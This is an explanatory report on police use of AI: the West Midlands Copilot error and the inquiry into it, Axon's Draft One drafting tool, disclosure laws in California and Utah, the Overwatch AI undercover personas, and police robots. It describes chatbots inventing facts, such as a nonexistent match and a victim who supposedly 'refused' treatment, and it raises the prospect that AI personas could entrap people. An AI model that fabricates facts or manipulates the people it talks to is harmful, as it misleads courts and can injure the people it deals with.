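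Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, said on 14 January that she no longer had confidence in Guildford. However, only the elected police and crime commissioner, Simon Foster, could dismiss him, as Campaign Against Antisemitism's *His Majesty’s Inspectorate of Constabulary publishes preliminary report into West Midlands Police* (2026) explains. The Home Affairs Committee thought Foster had seemed to put defending Guildford ahead of holding him to account. Guildford announced his retirement two days after Mahmood's statement, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar*. Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* reported in July that he received £57,800 on leaving.

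His temporary successor, Scott Green, switched off access to Copilot on his first day. Briefly's *Copilot banged up after AI hallucinates football violence* quotes remarks in which Green expected the force to use it again, but only after the case had concluded and the force had broader policy and guidelines. Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reported that the suspension was still in place on 5 March.

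Staff evidently had access to a tool they were not authorised to use for this work. Switching it off stops them using it on the force's systems, but an employee can still ask a chatbot on a personal phone, where supervisors are even less likely to find out.

### The misconduct investigation

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious allegations against police in England and Wales, opened an inquiry in January 2026. In an update on 26 August, the IOPC (2026) said it had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and was investigating five people. It saw indications that a senior officer, a staff member and Guildford may have committed gross misconduct, the most serious category. It is investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct.

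The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The senior officer allegedly failed to make sure the report was accurate, and Guildford may have failed to scrutinise it properly. The IOPC has yet to decide whether anyone should face disciplinary proceedings over these allegations, and had apparently announced no outcome by early December.

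The IOPC said the 24 October report "underpinned the decision" to ban the fans. Cooke's chronology shows that it could have supported only the decision to keep the ban. This may matter to the people accused, since the IOPC stresses the document's influence in its case against Guildford.

Investigators are therefore examining everyone from the person who ran the search to the chief constable. In the Lipps case, by contrast, the lawsuit names only a detective and the city that employed him. The West Midlands investigation didn't need a new law on AI, because existing standards of professional behaviour cover people who pass on unchecked claims.

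Police had some official advice on AI at the time. College of Policing's *New technology guidance and APPs published* (2025) announced national guidance in June 2025, less than three months before the Copilot search. Some forces also have their own rules. Surrey Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, shared with Sussex, names Copilot among the tools it covers but deals mainly with data management and cyber security.

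### Why the error came to light

Cooke's inspectors obtained about 200 documents, interviewed 20 people, and reviewed recordings of meetings. The parliamentary committee could question Guildford in public and call him back when his answers were unsatisfactory. As chief constable, he was clearly responsible for explaining what his force had done.

Probably nobody outside the force would have noticed the invented match if it had appeared in a report on a less controversial game. The Home Affairs Committee does not ordinarily examine the operational decisions of individual forces, but it made an exception because the ban had become a national controversy. *The Sunday Times* had also obtained the leaked report and asked Dutch police about its claims.

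Despite this scrutiny, the chief constable gave Parliament a false account of how his staff had produced the claim. He has not said whether the email of 5 September named Copilot as the source. An audit trail linking each statement in the report to its source would have let him answer the committee correctly in December. It would also have shown the silver commander that the West Ham match needed checking.

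Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026) records that the MP Dame Caroline Dinenage asked Mahmood in the Commons on 14 January whether police had relied on unverified AI in other important decisions. There was no public register of police AI tools, and even a complete one might not have included unauthorised searches.

### PoliceAI and its promised register

The national centre PoliceAI formally opened on 10 June 2026 with about 50 employees and £75 million from the Home Office over three years, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's announcement, *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026). In January, Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026) had put the centre's funding at £115 million.

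PoliceAI includes a laboratory that will test how well commercial products and open-source models perform in British police work, according to Digital Watch's *UK to launch national centre for AI in policing*. This could save forces from each testing the same product. One early project is a tool to prepare and check case files, which PoliceAI plans to introduce nationally in 2027. Another sorts images of child sexual abuse so that officers look at fewer of them. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, expects the centre to free up the equivalent of 3,000 officers, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026).

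Central testing works well for software that does one defined job, but less well for a general chatbot, which staff can ask about almost anything. A laboratory can establish that Copilot sometimes invents facts, but it can't ensure that an officer in Birmingham checks a particular answer.

PoliceAI promised a first version of its public register for autumn 2026 but appears not to have published one by early December, so the public still can't use it to find out which forces allow Copilot or for what purposes. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reported that researchers who mapped police AI earlier in the year found no single list of the tools. Statewatch's *Growing gap between power and regulation of police AI* says the researchers' own list is probably incomplete.

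The Dutch government already publishes this kind of information. The Algorithm Register's *Police GPT* (2026) describes an in-house chatbot that Dutch police have used since May 2026 to summarise information, rewrite text and answer questions about internal documents. The entry lists assessments of the chatbot, including one on data protection and one on ethics.

A similar British register would help the public see which tools police have approved, but it would not reveal unapproved use like the search in West Midlands. Forces could reduce such use by giving staff an approved chatbot that keeps logs. Staff would still need to mark which claims came from the chatbot, and somebody would have to check them. *AI under the radar* argues that the West Midlands case shouldn't stop public bodies from adopting new technology.

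Some campaigners and local officials want more outside scrutiny. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the civil liberties group Liberty calls for a named person to be accountable for every AI-assisted decision, a traceable record of how police reached it, and an independent regulator to enforce these rules. A new panel of independent experts will examine how Cambridgeshire's police force uses AI (Elworthy, 2026, *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*). West Midlands Police already had named commanders and a chief constable who had to answer to Parliament, but he had no reliable record of where the claim about the match came from.

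## Police reports drafted by AI

The claim about West Ham came from a general-purpose chatbot, which police staff had no permission to use for that work. American police departments buy AI made for writing reports. The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, a company that also sells body cameras and Taser stun guns. It drafts a report from the audio of an officer's body camera, and the officer edits and signs the draft. Axon at first kept no copy of these drafts, so if a report contained a false sentence, nobody could establish whether the software or the officer had written it.

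### Why a police report matters

The Federation of American Scientists notes that a police report is generally the only written record of an arrest, a reported crime or a car crash. Prosecutors read it when deciding whether to charge someone, and judges read it when deciding whether to release a suspect before trial. California's public defenders told legislators that prosecutors usually rely on reports "virtually 100 per cent" and do no investigation of their own, according to *SB 524* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill the defenders sponsored. The defenders have an interest in saying so, but the prosecutor and judge in the Lipps case also depended on what police gave them.

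Most convictions in American courts come from guilty pleas. Defendants who are offered a plea bargain weigh the evidence in the police report, and if they accept, no lawyer cross-examines the officer who signed it. When a case goes to trial, perhaps years later, the officer typically relies on the report for the details and can repeat its mistakes under oath.

Writing reports takes up a lot of police time. In one survey cited by the Federation, 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on them, and 14% spent more than four. Axon and a rival, Truleo, have claimed that AI can cut the work by 80% to 90%. Many departments can't fill their vacancies, so even a much smaller reduction would be valuable.

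### From the recording to the signature

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the procedure. When an officer stops recording, the system uploads and transcribes the audio, and about five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft. She selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether she made an arrest, and chooses a length from about 200 to 800 words. The software suggests details to add. She can type or dictate notes, and the language model works them into the draft along with the transcript.

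The model works from words, not pictures. If nobody mentioned a knife on the table, the draft can't include it unless the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see. It also advises them to repeat what people tell them, because the camera picks up its wearer's voice best. This makes the transcript more complete, but it may also make the officer's version of a conversation come through more clearly than the other person's.

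If the transcript lacks a necessary fact, the draft has a gap marked "INSERT", and the officer must deal with it before submitting the report. She can consult the recording and transcript beside the text as she edits. Then she types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report in detail and is willing to testify to its accuracy.

Axon has built in several other safeguards, but each department chooses which to use. By default, officers can't use Draft One for felonies or arrests, where an error in the report could do the most harm. A department can lift both restrictions. An officer can also get around a block by entering a different type of incident, although the log will record this.

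A department can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words in a draft. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer could meet the target without checking any facts. Another setting inserts absurd errors that the officer must remove, such as a spy network of highly trained squirrels. This catches officers who don't read the draft at all, but it is less useful against plausible mistakes, the kind language models tend to make.

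The Federation's memo gives examples of both kinds. In Utah, a film playing in the background of a recording reportedly led to a draft in which the officer turned into a frog. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, testing three kinds of AI in 2025, found a subtler error. Their input did not say why an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility, but the AI's report said that the victim had *refused* to go. A defence lawyer could use that to suggest the injuries were minor.

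The same team asked experienced officers to correct reports containing errors, and the officers missed many, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI text and knew they were taking part in a university exercise, so they may do better at work. But a detective in Oklahoma City has defended AI reports by saying, "Everything the AI-generated report says was heard", although the invented refusal shows that he is wrong.

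### What Axon kept and what it discarded

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on police records and Axon's manuals. The EFF found that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices. Another Axon employee compared the draft to work in a word processor, where nobody expects an officer to save every version.

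EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, whereas Draft One adds a second. This is a good answer because the AI draft shows which statements the officer accepted from somebody else's product, while earlier versions of her own text would show only how she changed her mind.

Axon promoted its audit log as the main way to keep the system transparent, according to EFF. The log recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the draft said. Some departments couldn't list the reports that AI had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were "not searchable". The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from a period of about four months, because each carried a searchable disclosure. Axon itself was tracking which reports used the software.

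Axon has since improved its records. The May 2026 guide describes a department-wide usage report and an option to keep the original draft. That option was due for release in December 2025 and is off unless an administrator turns it on. Axon still doesn't save the versions between the first draft and the final report.

Mark43's ReportAI, a competing product, draws on dispatch records as well as camera footage and logs what officers do with the AI, according to Stateline. The dispatch records could help an officer notice a wrong time or address. The logs' usefulness to a court depends on whether they contain the draft's actual words, which is unclear from the company's public description.

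### How one wrong sentence could reach a courtroom

Suppose someone breaks a shop window and the owner blames a neighbour called Cole. Officer Hall tells Cole that the owner saw him throw a bottle. Cole says, "Yeah, he told me that, but I was at work." A bus drowns out everything after "yeah", so the transcript records only that word of his reply. The language model then writes "Cole admitted throwing the bottle", because a sentence like that would often follow such an exchange in a police report.

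Hall reads the draft at the end of her shift. She remembers Cole saying "yeah", sees nothing odd and signs. A prosecutor reads that Cole confessed, and charges him. His lawyer warns him that a jury will probably believe the officer, so he may plead guilty to something he didn't do. If he insists on a trial, Hall rereads her report and testifies that he confessed.

Cole's lawyer may still be able to show from the recording that there was no clear confession. But without the draft, she can't find out how a confession got into the report. Hall can blame the software, and nobody can prove her wrong. Her superiors won't know whether she lied or read the draft carelessly.

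Someone needs the recording to discover the error, but if the department kept the AI's draft, the lawyer can compare it with the report to help establish who made the mistake. If both contain the confession, Hall appears to have failed to correct the AI's mistake, and the department should check whether the AI has turned other people's "yeah" into a confession. If the draft says only that Cole replied "yeah", Hall changed it and has to explain why.

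Even this may not currently work with Draft One, because Axon doesn't store the notes that officers type or dictate before the software generates a draft. If Hall had typed that Cole confessed, her statement would appear in the saved draft as if the AI had come up with it. The log would show that she had added notes, but not their contents. Departments can also let officers generate a draft from notes alone, leaving no recording to check the draft against.

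### Whether AI saves time or improves reports

Axon advertises a claim by police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that Draft One cut their report-writing time by 82%. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, expected the software to save time but thought this number "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates.

He and a police lieutenant in Manchester, New Hampshire, helped to run a randomised trial in a patrol division of 85 officers, with an analysis plan registered in advance. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reported that AI did not make report writing faster. In a survey after the trial, 48% of the officers who had used the tool still said it saved them time. Some of them may have been right, but their impressions are not a reliable measure of time saved.

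This is an early result, and language models have improved a lot since 2024. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but officers would still have to check each draft against their memory. EFF reported that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because, according to their deputy chief, reviewing the drafts used up some of the time saved by generating them.

*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), an evaluation of a drafting system by its own developers, is more favourable. Officers, again giving their own estimates, said the system saved them an average of 21.93 minutes per report, or 41.81% of the usual time. In a double-blind test, experts compared 113 pairs of reports written with and without the system. Reports written with AI scored significantly higher on two of six measures, including terminology (4.20 out of 5 against 3.97).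 The differences on the other four were too small to rule out chance.

Adams's team reached a less encouraging conclusion about quality in a study released in May 2026. They asked 92 police reviewers to rate 80 reports without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. The reviewers were all sergeants or above and had been responsible for approving reports for almost 22 years on average. According to the ACLU, they couldn't tell which reports were AI-assisted. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy. Those reports also used longer words and were harder to read. The study compared them to "a good college essay but a bad police report", as quoted in R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026).

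The accuracy result is not conclusive. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and the reviewers rated several qualities, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. The reports also probably came from the Manchester trial, in which case they show what the software could do in 2024. The reviewers approved both kinds of report at the same rate, which is more worrying for supervision. If the AI-assisted reports really were less accurate, a supervisor's approval did not filter them out.

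### Prosecutors' objections

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, does not accept any police narrative written with AI. In a memo to police, the office said it had "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market" but hoped that AI reports would become reliable in the near future. The policy was still in place in November 2026, according to the R Street Institute.

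The memo describes "an otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Even if such a mistake has no bearing on the defendant's guilt, the officer who signed the report has certified something false, and defence lawyers can raise it whenever she testifies in later cases. The prosecutors are therefore protecting their witnesses as well as defendants.

Other prosecutors have been less strict. The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, suggested that police disclose the use of Draft One in every report. WXYZ's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) explains that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use such tools, and that the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution.

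Prosecutors can refuse AI-assisted reports, as King County's did, without a new law, because they already decide which cases to bring. But this works only if police say when they have used AI. Experienced reviewers in the 2026 study couldn't identify the AI-assisted reports, and a busy prosecutor is unlikely to do better.

### What California and Utah require

Utah and California require police to disclose the use of AI in reports. Utah's SB 180 took effect in May 2025, and California's governor signed SB 524 that October. FindLaw (2026) gives the text of California's law, and the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives Utah's.

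| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 7 May 2025 |
| Disclosure | A fixed statement that AI helped to write the report, and the name of every AI program used | A disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content |
| Signature | The officer verifies that the facts are true and correct | The author certifies having read and reviewed the report for accuracy |
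| First AI draft | The agency keeps it as long as it keeps the report | No requirement |
| Audit trail | Who used the AI, and which recordings | No requirement |

In Utah, Cole's lawyer would learn that AI had helped write the report, but she would have no right under this law to a draft showing which sentences the AI produced. In California, the department should still have the draft, but under that state's law a draft is not the officer's statement, so the lawyer couldn't treat an AI sentence that Hall deleted as something Hall had once said.

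A July 2025 version of California's bill would have required a record of everyone who changed a report, but the final law leaves this out. If both an officer and her sergeant edit a draft, comparing it with the signed report will show what changed but not who made each change.

PORAC, the California police officers' association, opposed the bill. It argued that a disclosure on every page would make reports look unreliable even if AI had only corrected the grammar, and that keeping drafts would cost money. It also worried that the rules might cover spell-checkers. The final law applies to systems that draft narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. This wording should exclude ordinary spell-checkers, but it may also exclude a chatbot into which an officer types her notes.

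Some officers use general chatbots. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a judge found that an ICE agent had used ChatGPT to produce reports, and said this "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". California's law would not have covered that agent, because it applies only to state and local agencies. Utah's law defines generative AI more broadly than California's and covers other police records as well as reports.

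### Early signs of compliance

EFF warned in July 2025 that Draft One could not comply with California's bill because the product didn't keep drafts. Axon then scheduled a draft-retention option for December, two months after the governor signed the law and just before the law took effect. In this case legislation led Axon to change the product fairly quickly, but departments outside California and Utah may have no legal duty to use the new option.

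A California department can still break the law by choosing the wrong settings. It has to turn retention on, and one option automatically deletes a draft along with the recordings behind it. If the department keeps its reports longer than its recordings, the draft will be deleted too early. Axon's guide warns such departments not to use that option.

Most of the available evidence on compliance in 2026 is written policy. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* repeats the law's requirements and reminds staff that they are responsible for what their reports say. No California agency appears to have published an audit of whether its officers disclose AI use and whether it has the drafts. Such checks are possible, since police in Boulder, Colorado, have tried a monthly audit that compares AI-assisted reports with video.

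The San Diego Police Department (2025) first responded to SB 524 with an order that barred staff from using AI programs without its approval, and officers could not use AI to write reports. But on 31 July 2026 the department asked companies for information about report-writing software, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million. It said it wanted officers to respond to calls more quickly (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). The request was for planning and did not commit the city to buying anything.

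The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made each agency publish whether it required, ignored or let officers bypass safeguards such as planted errors and minimum edits. The state Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but the House killed it on 6 March by striking its enacting clause, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). Utah's 2025 law still requires departments to have an AI policy, but it doesn't require them to publish it or to say which safeguards they have turned off.

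## AI personas that talk to suspects online

Overwatch, an AI agent from the New York company Massive Blue, is meant to look for possible suspects online and converse with them under an invented identity. Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract for it, but as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly credited it with an arrest.

### What Overwatch does

Massive Blue advertises "lifelike virtual agents, which infiltrate and engage criminal networks", according to 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, a 2025 investigation based largely on public records. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* describes how the software scans open social media and other channels for possible suspects. The software then adopts a persona and contacts them by text message or on social media.

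Each persona has a biography. "Jason" is a shy, bilingual 14-year-old whose family comes from Ecuador. A "honeypot" persona is a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, who has Yemeni parents and speaks a Yemeni dialect of Arabic. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* (2025) describes "Heidi", a lonely, divorced 36-year-old activist. The company that makes the personas has also offered ones that pose as pimps, escorts, a college protester and an "external recruiter for protests".

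Massive Blue does not appear to have said whether an officer approves each message. Requiring approval would keep a human in the loop but lose much of the saving in staff time. Without it, somebody has to watch the conversations as they happen. If 50 personas each held 20 conversations a day, and a supervisor needed five minutes to read each conversation, reading them all would take 83 hours a day.

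### What Pinal County bought

The county's board of supervisors considered the agreement on 7 August 2024. The agenda, published by Pinal County (2024), listed it among the consent items, which American local boards usually approve together without debate. The agenda described the product as "innovative intelligence reporting" and said the company would deliver "crime leads", but didn't mention invented people or conversations with suspects.

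The Overwatch package included round-the-clock monitoring of social media and up to 50 personas in three categories of investigation, according to Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online*. Arizona's Department of Public Safety paid for it with a grant meant to prevent human trafficking. Kevin Cavanaugh, then a county supervisor, sat on the board that considered the contract. When he asked the sheriff's chief deputy to explain the program, the deputy declined to go into detail because "it's essentially trade secrets".

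Other agencies showed interest. Yuma County, also in Arizona, paid $10,000 for a trial in 2023 and did not renew it. Massive Blue gave a presentation to the Texas Department of Public Safety, which released some records only after the state's attorney general issued a ruling, according to Koebler's *Massive Blue (Texas Department of Public Safety)* (2024). The sheriff's office in Cochise County, Arizona, had 83 pages about the company, according to Koebler's *Massive Blue (Cochise County Sheriff's Office)*. Having these records doesn't mean either agency bought the product.

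Jason Koebler, a 404 Media reporter, also asked Pinal County for its policies, legal assessments and case reports on Overwatch. The correspondence in Koebler's *Massive Blue (Pinal County)* shows that the county released mostly emails. He appealed because the sales presentations and email attachments were missing. The county asked him to identify them, received no reply and closed the request.

404 Media found that Overwatch had led to no known arrests as of the summer of 2024. This is weak evidence against the product, because the county board was still considering the agreement that August. Criminal Legal News later reported that the sheriff had made no arrests after six months of use, although his office was following a lead in an arson case.

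Little appears to have changed since then, at least in public. In August 2026 a company was offering AI personas to police across the country, according to Here & Now's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026). That October, 404 Media listed cases in which police had used AI to catch suspects, and attributed none of them to Overwatch. The software may have produced nothing useful, or police may have made arrests from its leads without disclosing their source, as many have with face searches.

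### Why police want automated undercover work

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of online child abuse in the United States, received more than 546,000 reports of adults enticing children in 2024. This was nearly three times the 2023 figure, partly because a new law required internet companies to report such cases. No police force has enough officers to pose as a child in every chat room where this happens.

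In 2013, researchers at the Dutch charity Terre des Hommes posed in video chats as Sweetie, a computer-generated ten-year-old girl. The charity said that about 20,000 people approached her in ten weeks, and that it identified 1,000 of them. It later developed a version in which a chatbot held the conversations.

Undercover operations with human officers lead to arrests, but they take a lot of staff. In August 2025, police in Casa Grande, Pinal County, ran a two-day operation in which officers played all the children (Casa Grande Police Department, 2025). The City of Casa Grande reported ten arrests, and the department thanked ten partner organisations for their help. FOX 10 Phoenix reported that another operation, in June 2026, put ten more people in the county's jail. The Pinal County sheriff's office also joined the larger effort described in Phoenix Police Department's *Over 70 Child Predators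 Arrested in Operation Safe Online Summer*.

An AI persona could work all night, switch languages and hold many conversations at once. It could also spare officers from days of sexual conversation with people who want to abuse children. Massive Blue calls one of its components the "Virtual Investigator Protection Service". These are good reasons to try automation, but so far the evidence for the human operations is much better.

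### When AI makes only the photograph

Police already use AI in undercover work in a more limited way. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026) describes a case in Livonia, Michigan, where an investigator opened a dating app account in September 2026 with an AI-generated picture of a teenage boy called "Caleb". According to the officer's affidavit, a man messaged Caleb first, asked his age, and said he was interested after hearing that he was 15. The two exchanged messages for days. The officer identified the man using a Clearview search and other tools, and police arrested him when he arrived for a meeting.

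An officer in Connecticut used software that made her look 14 on video. Investigators in New York used AI-generated pictures of children to help catch a man who is now serving 12 years in federal prison.

The AI-generated picture of a child changes little in law. It may affect how old the suspect thought the child was, and his lawyer can show it to a jury and argue that it looks like an adult. But an officer chose where to post it, decided what to say and judged when there was enough evidence for an arrest. She swore to the facts in the affidavit and can answer questions about them in court. Police also avoid using a real child's photograph.

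Replacing the officer in the conversation with a chatbot matters much more, and can even affect whether the suspect has committed the offence. Arizona's law against luring a minor covers someone who solicits sex from "another person" who he has reason to think is a minor. It is no defence that the other person was really an adult, but a chatbot isn't a person, so the law may not apply. Prosecutors could probably charge an attempt instead, because that depends on what the suspect believed he was doing.

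### Who may be approached

American police generally don't need a warrant or any suspicion to talk to someone under a false name. The limits come mostly from internal rules. The guidelines for FBI undercover operations allow agents to offer someone the chance to commit a crime if there is reason to think that person is likely to do so. Agents may also set up the opportunity so that only people already inclined to the crime are likely to take it. Caleb's profile fits the second description fairly well, since it sat on an app until somebody wrote to it.

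According to Criminal Legal News, Overwatch selects people and then contacts them, so its criteria for a "possible suspect" take the place of an officer's judgement. Neither the company nor the county has published those criteria. A sensible minimum would be for an officer to approve each new target and record the reason, which takes far less time than approving every message.

In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 requires a senior officer to authorise anyone who forms a relationship with someone in order to obtain information covertly. The senior officer must find the operation necessary and proportionate. But the Act refers to a "person" who forms such a relationship. A force could argue that this excludes software, although a court might treat the officer who runs the software as that person.

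Some American rules would easily carry over to AI personas. The national network of task forces on internet crimes against children has told its investigators to let the suspect set the tone, pace and subject of a conversation. A developer can give a language model the same instruction and test how often it fails to follow it. But the network has also reserved undercover chats for sworn officers, a requirement that a company's chatbot can't meet.

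Once prosecutors have formally charged someone with a crime, the Constitution also bars police from secretly drawing out statements about that crime without a lawyer present. An undercover officer can check whether a suspect faces charges, but a system that contacts people automatically would need up-to-date charging information for everyone it talks to, which it may not have.

The people a persona contacts may also be victims. A persona posing as an escort could find itself talking to a trafficked woman, and an officer who realised this could try to get her help. Criminal Legal News asks what would happen if a persona told a victim or suspect to commit suicide, as other chatbots have done. The company could program its software to alert a person to signs of danger, but somebody would have to be on duty to respond.

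### Entrapment across thousands of conversations

Entrapment is when police persuade someone to commit a crime he wasn't already willing to commit. The Blaze's *New AI policing program could entrap innocent Americans*, a conservative opinion piece, objects that Overwatch could do this, as does Criminal Legal News, which campaigns for prisoners' rights.

To claim entrapment in Arizona, a defendant must admit the main elements of the offence. He must also prove by clear and convincing evidence that the idea for the crime started with officers "or their agents", that they urged him to commit it, and that he was not predisposed to do so. Officers may lie about who they are and may offer an opportunity to commit the crime. "Agents" means those acting on behalf of the police, which would probably include Massive Blue. Otherwise a department could avoid the defence by paying a company to do the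 persuading.

Federal law protects defendants more, because the prosecution has to prove they were predisposed to commit the crime. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government investigators sent a Nebraska farmer letters from invented organisations for 26 months before he ordered illegal pictures of minors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he was predisposed before the government first approached him.

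That ruling matters for any system that only supplies leads. If a persona talks to a man for three weeks before a detective takes over and arranges the meeting, the detective can testify about her own messages, in which he may seem eager. But the court has to ask what he was like before the first contact, so the prosecution still needs the three weeks of AI conversation.

Entrapment law can deal with one such conversation, but it works less well for thousands. Suppose a system messages 10,000 men, of whom 20 are already looking for a child to abuse. Suppose also that one in 500 of the others gives in to a persistent, flattering stranger but would never have offended otherwise. Police would then have about 40 suspects, half of whom the system had turned into offenders. Each of those men would have to raise entrapment separately, and his jury would probably hear nothing about the thousands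 who refused.

Waiting for suspects to make contact, as the officer did with Caleb, would greatly reduce this problem. Automation could also help defendants, because if the company keeps every conversation, an expert can count how often the personas mentioned sex or money first. She could run the same software again with a simulated suspect to see what it does, which nobody can do with a detective. But the company would have to preserve the version it used at the time and let the defence examine it.

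### Who testifies about the conversation

A suspect's own messages are generally admissible against him, whether he sent them to a person or to software. The persona's messages can be admitted as context, because prosecutors don't need the jury to believe that "Jason" is really 14. So a court would probably not exclude a conversation just because software wrote one side of it.

Someone still has to show that the record is genuine and complete. Criminal Legal News asks whether Overwatch digitally signs its logs, which would reveal later changes, and whether detectives can leave messages out. An officer who wrote the messages can swear that nothing is missing, although she might be lying or mistaken. With an AI persona, the witness would more likely be a Massive Blue employee, who could explain how the system stores messages but not necessarily why it sent a particular one.

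Police might prefer to treat the persona like a confidential informant, whose identity courts sometimes let them withhold. That privilege exists to protect people from retaliation, and a chatbot needs no such protection. The privilege is also weakest when the informant took part in the alleged crime, as the persona would have, because the defendant may have no other witness. Although a chief deputy can refuse to discuss "trade secrets" with a county supervisor, a judge can order the prosecution to hand over the persona's logs or drop the case.

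### Personas at protests

The protester personas raise a different problem, since protest is legal. They appear in Massive Blue's sales material, and there is no public evidence that a department has used one. 404 Media noted in 2025 that the Trump administration had revoked the visas of hundreds of students, many of whom had protested against Israel's war in Gaza. A foreign student might reasonably stop discussing politics online if any new acquaintance could be an AI persona run by the police.

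American courts offer limited protection against this. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that people could not sue over the Army's surveillance of political activity just because its existence discouraged them from speaking. They had to show a more specific injury. But an "external recruiter for protests" would go further than surveillance. If police software encouraged people to join a demonstration, and officers then arrested some of them there, the police would have helped create the event they were investigating.

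Local rules can be stricter than the Constitution. Police in Memphis, Tennessee, used a fake Facebook account under the name "Bob Smith" to befriend activists and follow their plans. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that the department had violated a 1978 court agreement that barred it from gathering political intelligence. A police sergeant ran the account, and lawyers could question him under oath about what he did with it. The agreement's ban concerned the purpose of the surveillance, so it would also apply if software had written the messages.

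## Police robots and the use of force

In July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a robot. An officer operated the robot remotely. So far, no police force appears to have let a machine decide by itself to injure someone. But software already does much of the flying for police drones, and some companies sell or have proposed armed drones.

### The Dallas robot bomb

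Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot dead five officers on 7 July during a protest against police brutality. Police cornered him in a college building. They used a robot to carry in a pound of C4, a plastic explosive, which they detonated near him. David Brown, then the police chief, said soon afterwards that he decided to use the robot because negotiations had failed, according to KFYO, a Texas radio station. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *No charges for Dallas officers who killed sniper during rally* (2018) describes this use of a robot as a first for an American police department.

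Brown clearly had to answer for the killing, because he said the decision was his and the robot made none. The policy he followed is less clear. Public accounts mention no Dallas rule on arming robots, so he apparently relied on the general rules for deadly force.

Almost 19 months after the attack, prosecutors announced that a grand jury, a group of citizens who decide whether to bring criminal charges, had declined to charge the officers. They noted that a grand jury has to examine every police shooting, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. But a grand jury considers whether someone committed a crime, not whether a police department should put bombs on robots. The authorities also withheld the negotiation transcripts, KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reported, so the public could not check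 Brown's claim that talking had failed.

### San Francisco's two votes

San Francisco debated the same use of robots before any emergency, because a state law required it to. Under California's Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), passed in 2021, police must write a policy that lists their "military" equipment and its uses, and the local elected body must approve it in public. San Francisco's police owned remote-controlled robots, so their policy had to cover how officers could use them.

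On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to approve a policy that would let police use a robot to kill if someone's life was in imminent danger and the risk outweighed any other way of using force. Lauer (2022) reported that the robots could carry explosives. In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the police chief, William Scott, called such robots "a last resort option" for incidents of mass violence.

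The board had to vote twice before the policy could go to the mayor, and the second vote is usually a formality. After a week of protests, the supervisors instead banned police from using robots for deadly force. The Associated Press reported a unanimous vote, but Engadget's *San Francisco reverses approval of killer robot policy* reports a vote of 8 to 3. The two reports may refer to different motions.

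San Francisco's supervisors barred police robots from using deadly force "for now" and sent the question back to a committee, according to OPB's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022). They do not appear to have lifted the ban since. In June 2026 EFF was still citing the city as the first to adopt such a ban, but it considers the ban too narrow and wants rules that also cover drones and the use of pepper spray and Tasers.

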